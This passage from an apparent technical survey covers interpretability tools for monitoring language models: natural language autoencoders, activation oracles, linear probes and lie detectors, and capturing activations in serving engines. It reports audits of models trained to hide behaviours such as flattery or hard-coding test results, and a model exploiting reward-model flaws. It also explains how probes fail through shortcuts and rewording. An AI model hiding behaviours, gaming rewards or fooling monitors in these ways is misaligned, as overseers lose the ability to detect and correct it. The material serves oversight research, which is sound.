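r  →  r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖
```

This adds the direction of the activation h, scaled to the length of r. The oracle then answers a question in ordinary text. The code is public, and so are trained weights for several models, including Gemma-3-12B-it.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, need no questions with known answers. An NLA is a pair of models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both begin as copies of the model under study, and training has two stages:

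1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to a good reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions.

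The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

```
FVE = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction)
          / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)
```

The first stage gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

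The training code for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) is public. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) lists the four released NLAs, each of which reads one layer of a model: Qwen2.5-7B (layer 20), Gemma-3-12B (layer 32), Gemma-3-27B (layer 41) and Llama-3.3-70B (layer 53). Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* page (2026) runs the NLAs for the two largest models in a web browser.

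*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains a reader for the narrower task of listing the instructions that a model is following. PRISM reads activations from the last 128 tokens of a reply, without access to the prompt. A judge model compares its list with the true instructions. The training reward is the share of true instructions that PRISM found, minus 0.4 times the share of its list that is invented, with a further penalty for lists that are far too long or too short. For example, if there are four instructions and PRISM lists three of them plus an invented one, the reward is 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65. On Qwen3.5-9B the average was 0.754, against 0.532 for the best earlier method. The earlier methods were not trained for this task, so some of the gap is to be expected. The code and data are public.

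### How a fluent description can be wrong

NLA training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, but doesn't check whether they are true. Denamganaï proves that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description is true, using an example in which the verbalizer consistently writes "Rome" for "Paris" and "Paris" for "Rome", and the reconstructor swaps them back. Every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but the text would mislead readers.

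Real NLAs start from ordinary English descriptions, which makes a complete swap unlikely. But an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, shows that a high FVE is little evidence that an NLA's descriptions are true. They started one NLA from deliberately implausible descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.68, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. A standard NLA reached 0.70, and only 7.6% of its claims were plausible.

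Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in their own NLAs, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 produced a false claim that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle. Most of the false claims were similarly related to the text's subject. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These patterns come from claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself. It is much harder to test whether they also hold for claims about what the model intends or believes.

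An additional problem with activation oracles is that the question itself suggests an answer. The same researchers trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could shift test scores by 10%. One oracle, when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

Training can reduce errors that a judge model can check. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added 50 training steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but with much longer training of this kind, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

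### Do the descriptions reveal more than the transcript?

Anyone who can read a model's activations can normally read the conversation too, so a description of the activations is useful only if it adds information beyond the conversation. In October 2026, Denamganaï tested whether descriptions do this on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using the released NLAs and about 95 real conversations per model.

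In the first experiment, a judge model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a lineup with up to eight false ones, each of which changed one or two facts. The judge saw either the transcript or the NLA's description of one activation near the end. The score was the share of false accounts that the true one beat. Some lineups give away the answer by their wording, so Denamganaï also ran the judge with evidence from the wrong conversation and used that score as a floor:

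```
gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)
```

With the NLA for Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12%.

| What the judge read | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B | Gain, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 99.7% | about 100% |
| NLA description | 12% | 26% |
| Activation oracle's answer | not tested | 19% |
| Logit lens tokens | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The NLA descriptions were good enough to tell one conversation from another, with a score of 0.857 for Qwen, but they mostly lacked the details that separate a true account from a similar false one. This experiment could not have shown that the descriptions have an advantage over the transcript, because the transcript contained every fact at issue.

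In the second experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The task was to tell whether the hint had changed the answer or the model would have given the same answer anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a separate run without the hint. A judge who knows the right answers could guess that a wrong hint caused a wrong answer, so the fairest comparison uses only questions with wrong hints in both groups.

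On those questions, the Qwen NLA's descriptions didn't help the judge, and no other way of reading the descriptions gained more than 8%. None of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations mentioned a hint. But the activations did contain the missing information, since a linear probe separated the two kinds of case with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma.

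The study read activations at only one token position per question, so a description at another token might have mentioned the hint. The activation oracle was also unlikely to mention it, because its prompt was "Describe this text." instead of a question about the hint, and its input came from a layer it had not been trained on.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar result with behaviour from real conversations. They edited prompts and measured whether the model's behaviour changed. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 replies when its parameters were named `max` and `min`, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the effects of such edits, either from the transcript alone or with the added help of an SAE, an activation oracle or an NLA. None of the three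 tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but NLA text described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The team includes developers of activation oracles and NLAs, who had reason to hope for a better result.

Bazzani and Mossing did find a case where descriptions were more useful than the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. Activations can therefore hold knowledge that a model fails to use when asked for it. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the document, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the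 document or the descriptions, so an operator with access to a stronger model might do better to have it read the text.

### Finding hidden behaviour

Audits are a harder test of the tools because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the model's behaviour. A run succeeded if one of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

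The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. It did best with black-box tools, which need no access to activations. In these tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran the target on them and showed the agent the results. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when the target wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the helper supplied the first words of the target's reply.

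The white-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

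Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of the tools' output. One model cheated on impossible coding tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The tools did help with a model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The SAE raised the number of successful runs from one in 16 to eight, and the activation oracle raised it to 14, though two of the black-box tools reached 15.

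AuditBench did not include NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited known flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without searching the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this, and an SAE did not help. The choice of layer was critical, since the text from an NLA for a later layer never mentioned the reward model.

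The developers recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then test by other methods. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any obvious clue, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They searched for it and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that nobody would have known to ask an activation oracle the right question, and that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than a yes to a leading question.

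This use is compatible with the poor results above, because a hypothesis can be valuable even if most of the description around it is wrong, as long as someone checks it. The compute an NLA needs also limits it to this kind of use. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a 10,000-token conversation means generating five million tokens, and the developers consider anything longer impractical. If a description points to a property worth watching for, a team can collect labelled examples of it and train a probe, which needs little enough compute to run on every token.

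## How is a probe built and trained?

Most probes are linear classifiers. They multiply each number in an activation by a weight, add up the results and add a constant. Fitting one to a few thousand stored activations usually takes seconds. Choosing the examples takes much longer and matters more, because the probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, whether or not that is the intended property.

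### Defining the property and collecting examples

A team first has to decide what counts as a positive example. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looks for conversations, such as those involving medical or investment advice, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Deception is harder to define. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even though it is following its instructions. Another team could reasonably label the same reply as honest role-play and would end up with a different probe.

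The next step is to collect labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent high- and low-stakes situations and then write user messages for them in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages rated 4 to 7 from both the training and test data. This gives clean labels but removes the borderline conversations that a monitor would encounter in use, so the test results are probably somewhat too good.

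Positive examples are often scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. Compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average when there were one to ten positives, but made almost no difference when there were 50 to 150. They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam examples. Doubling the number of positives with generated examples helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so a subtler property may well need more examples.

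The examples are then split into three sets. The training set is used to fit the probe's weights, the validation set to choose between layers and other settings, and the test set to measure the finished probe once. If a team tries 30 layers on the test set and reports the best one, part of the result is luck. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also made the sets differ on purpose. For one group of harmless requests, they validated only on requests unrelated to coding and tested only on coding requests.

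### Choosing a layer and tokens

Researchers usually choose the layer by cross-validation. For each layer, they split the training data into, for example, five parts, train on four, measure the AUROC on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and took the earliest layer with the highest score. That was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for high stakes. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in a larger Llama model. Kramár and colleagues took the middle layer, which is a sensible place to start.

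A probe that scores best at a very early layer may have learned something other than the intended concept. For two of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested, the earliest layers with the best score on a held-out validation set were layers 4 and 5, plausibly because the training examples differed in some simple feature of their wording, which early layers already represent. The researchers instead used a separate dataset of deceptive role-play to choose the layers, and picked 22 and 36.

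The choice of tokens also affects a probe's accuracy. Bajwa and Poesio left out the formatting tokens in their high-stakes data because these were the same in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the last token of the user's message with the last formatting token before the model's reply. Using the formatting token raised accuracy from 43% to 65% on one dataset of attacks but lowered it from 71% to 29% on another.

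### Fitting a logistic probe

The standard probe is logistic regression. With x as the activation, w as a vector of weights and b as a constant, the formulas are:

```
z    = w · x + b
p    = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
loss = −[ y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]
```

The label y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and p is the probe's score, between 0 and 1. Take an invented activation with only three numbers, x = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6), and let w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1:

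```
w · x = 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 1.7
z     = 1.7 − 1 = 0.7
p     = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)) = 0.668
```

If the example is harmful, the loss is −ln(0.668) = 0.40. If it is harmless, the loss is −ln(0.332) = 1.10. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss over all training examples. For a harmful example, each step adds a small multiple of (1 − p) · x to w, which raises the score of similar activations.

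An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers per activation. With 2,000 training examples, a linear probe can then almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training set says nothing. To limit this overfitting, most implementations add a penalty that grows with the squared length of w. The following code uses the settings from Fomin's experiments, with an added step that brings all coordinates to the same scale:

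```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

probe = make_pipeline(
    StandardScaler(),
    LogisticRegression(C=1.0, class_weight="balanced", max_iter=10_000),
)
```

A smaller `C` means a stronger penalty. The `"balanced"` setting gives the rarer class more weight, which Tyagi and Heimersheim also did in their experiments with few positive examples.

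### Difference of means

A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones and uses the result as the direction:

```
d     = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)
score = d · x
```

If the averages are (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, −0.2), then d = (0.8, 0, 0.4) and the activation above scores 0.72. The midpoint between the averages scores 0.48, so the activation falls on the positive side. The score isn't a probability, and the cut-off has to come from data.

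This method has no settings to tune, which makes it a good baseline. However, it gives a lot of weight to any coordinate whose average differs greatly between the classes, even if that coordinate varies so much within each class that it predicts the class poorly. Logistic regression can learn to give such a coordinate less weight. A variant of difference of means corrects for this variation by multiplying d by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix.

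Neither logistic regression nor difference of means always performs better. On real conversations that differed from the training data, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic probe detected high stakes with an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.737 for difference of means. For sycophancy, a difference-of-means probe performed best, with an AUROC of 0.879.

### From many token scores to one

A probe can score every token of a text, but a monitor usually needs one score for the whole text. Let s_j be the probe's value of z at token j, and n the number of tokens. The main rules for combining the scores (pooling) are:

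```
mean                     (1/n) · (s_1 + … + s_n)
maximum                  max over j of s_j
exponential moving avg.  e_j = α · s_j + (1 − α) · e_(j−1),  with e_0 = 0;
                         then max over j of e_j
max of rolling means     max over t of (1/T) · (s_(t−T+1) + … + s_t)
attention                sum over j of a_j · (v · y_j),
                         where a_j = exp(q · y_j) / sum over k of exp(q · y_k)
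MultiMax                 sum over heads h of [ max over j of (v_h · y_j) ]
```

The moving average gives recent tokens the most weight, and Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5. A rolling mean averages each run of T neighbouring tokens. The attention rule uses two learned vectors, q to weight each token and v to score it. In the Gemini probes, y_j is the output of a small neural network applied to the activation, and the probe sums the results of several heads, each with its own q and v. MultiMax keeps the heads but takes each one's highest token score instead of a weighted average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines two of these rules by taking attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest.

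Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which five in a row are harmful (the numbers are invented). Harmful tokens score 6 and all others −2, and the probe raises an alarm above 0. The average is:

```
(995 × (−2) + 5 × 6) / 1,000 = −1.96
```

A text with no harmful tokens averages −2, so the five harmful tokens barely change the average. The maximum is 6, which is easily high enough to detect them. But a harmless text gets the same maximum if a single word scores 6, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. The table also includes a third text, which has the same five harmful tokens among 100,000. Its results for the attention rule use an assumed q · y of 5 for high-scoring tokens and 0 for the rest.

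| Rule | Five harmful tokens in 1,000 | One stray word in 1,000 | Five harmful tokens in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.96 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 2.00 | 5.75 |
| Max of rolling means, T = 10 | 2.00 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| Attention, one head | 1.42 | −0.97 | −1.94 |

With one head, MultiMax gives the same result as the maximum. Attention works on the shorter texts but fails on the longest one, because the small weights of 99,995 ordinary tokens add up. The rolling-mean method classifies all three texts correctly, but only because the window suits the example. With a window of 40 tokens, the harmful text would score −1 and go undetected.

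Taking a maximum also makes false alarms more likely as texts get longer. If each harmless token has a one in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm 9.5% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost always does. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging probes missed most attacks in very long inputs, while some maximum-based probes flagged many harmless inputs.

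For short texts, the best rule depends on which tokens carry the evidence. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in the last word, so probes on the last token did well and averaging did badly. In the high-stakes task, where the whole conversation matters, averaging scored 0.774 with logistic regression, compared with 0.687 for the last token. McKenzie and colleagues also found that the last token worked poorly for this task.

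More complicated probes need more care in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error, although architecture mattered much more than the starting point. They also compared architectures on the open model Gemma-2 9B, using short texts from the same datasets as the training examples. Attention probes beat logistic regression by about 0.03 AUROC. But their own linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, against 0.94 for logistic regression, probably because they had tuned the training settings for larger probes. A fair comparison therefore needs a well-tuned linear baseline.

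### What a probe can learn by mistake

A probe can score well through shortcut learning, where it detects something that only correlates with the intended property in the training data.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* how strongly a probe can depend on phrasing. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones and got over 98% accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. They then used GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one dataset, the accuracy of the probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 20.6% because it still classified most of the rewritten requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless versions, accuracy rose to 96.0%. Single words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming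 vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Topic and length can cause similar problems. If all the harmful examples are about chemistry and none of the harmless ones are, a chemistry detector will get a perfect score. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes a length shortcut in classifiers for fake news and sarcasm. These classifiers read text, but activations probably carry information about length too. The paper points out that randomly holding out 20% of a dataset can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works just as well on the held-out part.

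A probe can take an especially easy shortcut by learning to recognize which dataset an example came from. Fomin combined 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, then merged two closely related ones, leaving 17. Eleven of these were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was enough to know the label. A classifier could identify an example's dataset from sparse autoencoder features with 96.6% accuracy.

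A probe can also learn the wording of an instruction. One common way to train a lie detector is to put the same true statements after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest. Leaving the instruction's tokens out of the training data doesn't solve the problem, because attention carries information about them to later tokens. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe of this type on replies from models playing characters such as flat-earthers. Its AUROC was 0.862 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. When both followed the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

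The same researchers also set up questions where the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer did not. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, meaning they mostly ranked the false answers as more truthful. These probes had apparently learned to detect instruction-following, which usually coincided with truth in their training data.

### Checking for shortcuts

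**Matched pairs** differ only in the intended property, so a probe can't use topic, length or style to predict the label. Any other difference that remains can become a new shortcut, as the honest and dishonest instructions did. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that obeying meant giving a false answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. A plain logistic probe trained on this mix had an AUROC of 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. It also got a perfect score on the formatting questions, but that is weaker evidence because the researchers had designed the training data to remove this shortcut. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of their shortcut tests but scored only 0.171 on the shared character prompts.

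**Splits by source or template** keep whole groups of similar examples out of training. Fomin trained on all datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. In scikit-learn this takes only a few more lines, where `X` holds one activation per text, `y` the labels and `source` the name of each text's dataset or template:

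```python
from sklearn.model_selection import LeaveOneGroupOut, cross_val_predict
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score

scores = cross_val_predict(probe, X, y, groups=source,
                           cv=LeaveOneGroupOut(), method="decision_function")
print(roc_auc_score(y, scores))
```

The result for each source is worth checking as well as the total. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied the same method to 29 datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets was 25 to 30 percentage points, compared with about one point in ordinary cross-validation. The choice of dataset mattered more than the type of probe.

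**A bag-of-words baseline** is a classifier that sees only which words occur in a text and how often. If it does as well as the probe, the test can't show that the activations add anything. Wang and colleagues found that a word-count classifier usually exceeded 95% accuracy on their data, close to the probes. McKenzie and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier to remove training examples whose labels were given away by words such as "minor" or "trivial". Probes can beat text-based baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that detect which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right about the targeted aspect of the request 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings.

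**Control tasks** measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They come from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so a probe could succeed only by learning the label of each word separately. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

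| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely better on the real task but much better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations.

Control tasks can also test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC on average for Llama 3.1 8B, so they must be using more than position. A team with several datasets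 could give each dataset a random label. If a probe predicts those labels well on held-out examples, it can use the source dataset as a shortcut.

Both low and high selectivity can be misread. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high control score, which lowers selectivity, may come from activations that make a word's identity easy to read rather than from the probe's capacity to memorize. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the intended property. But a probe that had learned text length instead would also have high selectivity, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

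### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe without shortcuts shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. One way to test for use is to remove the probe's direction from the activations:

```
u  = w / ‖w‖
x' = x − (u · x) · u
```

After this edit, w · x' is zero for every activation, so the probe gives them all the same score. If the model's behaviour changes much more than it does after removing a random direction, the model probably relies on something along w. If nothing changes, the result is less clear, because the same information may also exist in other directions or reach later layers by another route.

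The opposite test adds the direction to activations that lack the property. Bajwa and Poesio added directions to the activations of low-stakes conversations. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average low-stakes activation to the high-stakes average. They then measured how far this shifted the model's yes/no answer about whether a conversation was high-stakes, relative to the normal gap in answers between the two kinds of conversation. At strength 2, the difference-of-means direction shifted the answer by 1.34 times the gap and the logistic direction by 0.32 times, although the logistic probe was the better detector. This fits Drechsel and Herbold's finding that the best directions for detection are usually not the best for changing behaviour.

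The effect of steering also depends on which behaviour is measured. Adding the direction changed how the model classified a conversation but had little effect on what it wrote. When the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, a judge model's rating of how high-stakes they were rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10, even with the difference-of-means direction. A probe can be a useful detector without passing either test, as long as the correlation it relies on also holds in the data it is used on.

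## How can activations be read while a model serves users?

Companies that serve a model to many people at once run it in a serving engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang. Both run PyTorch models, so a developer can attach hooks to the layers. But the engine rearranges the computation to keep the graphics processor (GPU) busy, so a hook that works in a notebook may return another user's activations, miss most of the reply or slow down every request. Several open tools, most released in 2026, deal with these problems. Some save activations for later analysis, some read them during live traffic, and a few can change or stop a reply.

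### Why research code breaks in a serving engine

An engine first processes a request's prompt many tokens at a time (prefill), then generates the reply one token at a time (decoding). Decoding for a single user leaves most of the GPU idle, so engines use continuous batching, in which each forward pass combines tokens from many requests, and requests join or leave between passes. Each layer then works on one table with a row for every token and no boundary between users. The expression `output[0, -1]`, which selected the last token of the first text in the earlier GPT-2 hook, selects a single number from this table, the last coordinate of the first row.

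Engines also split long prompts into pieces (chunked prefill) so that they don't delay other requests. A long prompt's activations therefore arrive over several forward passes.

If a request starts with the same text as an earlier one, such as a shared system prompt, the engine can reuse the stored keys and values and skip computing activations for those tokens. In SGLang's *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), a user reports that repeating a prompt reduced the returned activations to those of a single token. A probe on the last prompt token should still work, but a probe that averages over the prompt can give a different score the second time. One remedy is to store activations alongside the keys and values, as LMCache's *Hidden states* describes.

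Python hooks don't run when the engine replays a CUDA graph, which is a recorded sequence of GPU operations. Starting each operation from Python takes a little time, which adds up in decoding because the operations are so short. To avoid this delay, the engine records the sequence once and replays it at every step. Turning CUDA graphs off lets the hooks run but slows decoding.

The activations also have to get from the GPU to the CPU, where most probe code runs. Suppose a server processes 50,000 prompt tokens per second with Qwen3-8B (36 layers):

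```
one layer:   50,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 0.41 GB per second
all layers:  0.41 GB × 36             = 14.7 GB per second
```

A PCIe 4.0 connection, a common link between GPU and CPU, carries at most about 32 GB per second in each direction, and the engine needs some of that. Copying one layer's activations uses little of the connection's bandwidth, but copying all 36 layers would use almost half. If the hook waits for each copy to finish, the GPU sits idle during the copy.

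Large models run on several GPUs, each of which computes part of every layer. The GPUs add up their partial results, and afterwards each one holds the same residual stream. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that capturing activations before this addition gives only partial vectors, while capturing them afterwards on every GPU gives duplicates. The simplest solution is to capture them on only one GPU, after the addition.

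### From rows to requests

The engine keeps records of which rows belong to which request, since it has to send each reply to the right user. A monitoring tool can use the same records. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, presents an open-source library that runs probes inside vLLM and gives the calculation it uses. In code, it looks roughly like this:

```python
def map_rows(step, prompt_length):
    rows, offset = [], 0
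    for request, computed, scheduled in step:
        for k in range(scheduled):
            position = computed + k
            generated = position >= prompt_length[request]
            rows.append((offset + k, request, position, generated))
        offset += scheduled
    return rows
```

Here `computed` is the number of the request's tokens that the model has already processed, and `scheduled` is the number it will process in this step. Take request A with a prompt of three tokens and request B with a prompt of six, on a server that handles at most seven tokens per step:

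| Step | Request | Already computed | Scheduled | Rows | Positions in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 3 | 0–2 | 0–2 (prompt) |
| 1 | B | 0 | 4 | 3–6 | 0–3 (prompt) |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 (first generated token) |
| 2 | B | 4 | 2 | 1–2 | 4–5 (prompt) |

In step 1, the server has room for A's whole prompt and the first four tokens of B's. In step 2, it processes A's first generated token and the rest of B's prompt. Row 2 holds A's last prompt token in step 1 and B's last prompt token in step 2, so a tool that reused the mapping from step 1 would assign B's score to A. Always taking the last row wouldn't work either, because in step 1 that row holds a token from the middle of B's prompt.

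In 2025, an SGLang user reported that SGLang attached the prompt activations for a whole batch to one or a few of the outputs. The bug didn't appear when requests were sent one at a time, so a test with a single request would have missed it.

### vLLM's own extraction

vLLM has been able to save activations without a plugin since version 0.18. The feature builds on speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens for the main model to check at once. Some draft models take the main model's activations as input, so vLLM already had code for passing them along. Schmitt-Ulms describes how the extraction reuses it:

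1. vLLM sets up a dummy draft model, which receives the activations of the chosen layers.
2. The dummy model has its own key-value cache and writes the activations there instead of computing attention. vLLM reserves GPU memory for this cache and manages it like any other.
3. A cache connector, a component that normally moves keys and values between machines, writes the activations to a file.

This command saves one layer of Qwen3-8B to a folder in the computer's main memory:

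```bash
SPEC='{"num_speculative_tokens": 1, "method": "extract_hidden_states",
  "draft_model_config": {"hf_config": {"eagle_aux_hidden_state_layer_ids": [20]}}}'
CACHE='{"kv_role": "kv_producer", "kv_connector": "ExampleHiddenStatesConnector",
  "kv_connector_extra_config": {"shared_storage_path": "/dev/shm/activations"}}'

vllm serve Qwen/Qwen3-8B --no-enable-chunked-prefill \
  --speculative_config "$SPEC" --kv_transfer_config "$CACHE"
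```

With each response, vLLM returns the path of a file containing the activations and token IDs. The first version of this feature saved only prompt tokens and held up the server while it wrote to disk. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, users can now include generated tokens by setting `include_output_tokens`, and eight threads write the files in the background. An operator can let clients choose where to save a file, but this is off by default because a malicious client could write anywhere on the server.

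This is a convenient way to collect training data for a probe, since it needs no extra software and uses the same engine that will later serve the model. It is less suitable for live monitoring. It requires chunked prefill to be off, so a long prompt can hold up other requests, and the stored activations leave less GPU memory for the ordinary cache. The client also doesn't get the file path until the response arrives, which is too late to stop the reply.

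According to the September 2026 release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0*, that version added the feature to Model Runner V2, a rewrite of the code that prepares each batch and runs the model. It also made the new runner the default for all models, except in a few cases the runner doesn't support yet. The change affects most of the plugins below because they depend on this part of vLLM. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* explains that the rewrite moves bookkeeping from the CPU to the GPU, so a plugin that relies on the old CPU records may stop working.

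### vLLM-Lens and nnsight

The UK AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens, developed by Alan Cooney, lets users choose which activations to return for each request. A request with `extra_args={"output_residual_stream": [20]}` in its sampling settings returns the residual stream at layer 20 along with the reply. Another request in the same batch can include a steering vector, which the plugin adds only to that request's activations. According to the package page for version 1.1.0, hooks copy the requested activations to CPU memory and compress them without loss. When several GPUs share each layer, only one captures activations, but all apply the steering.

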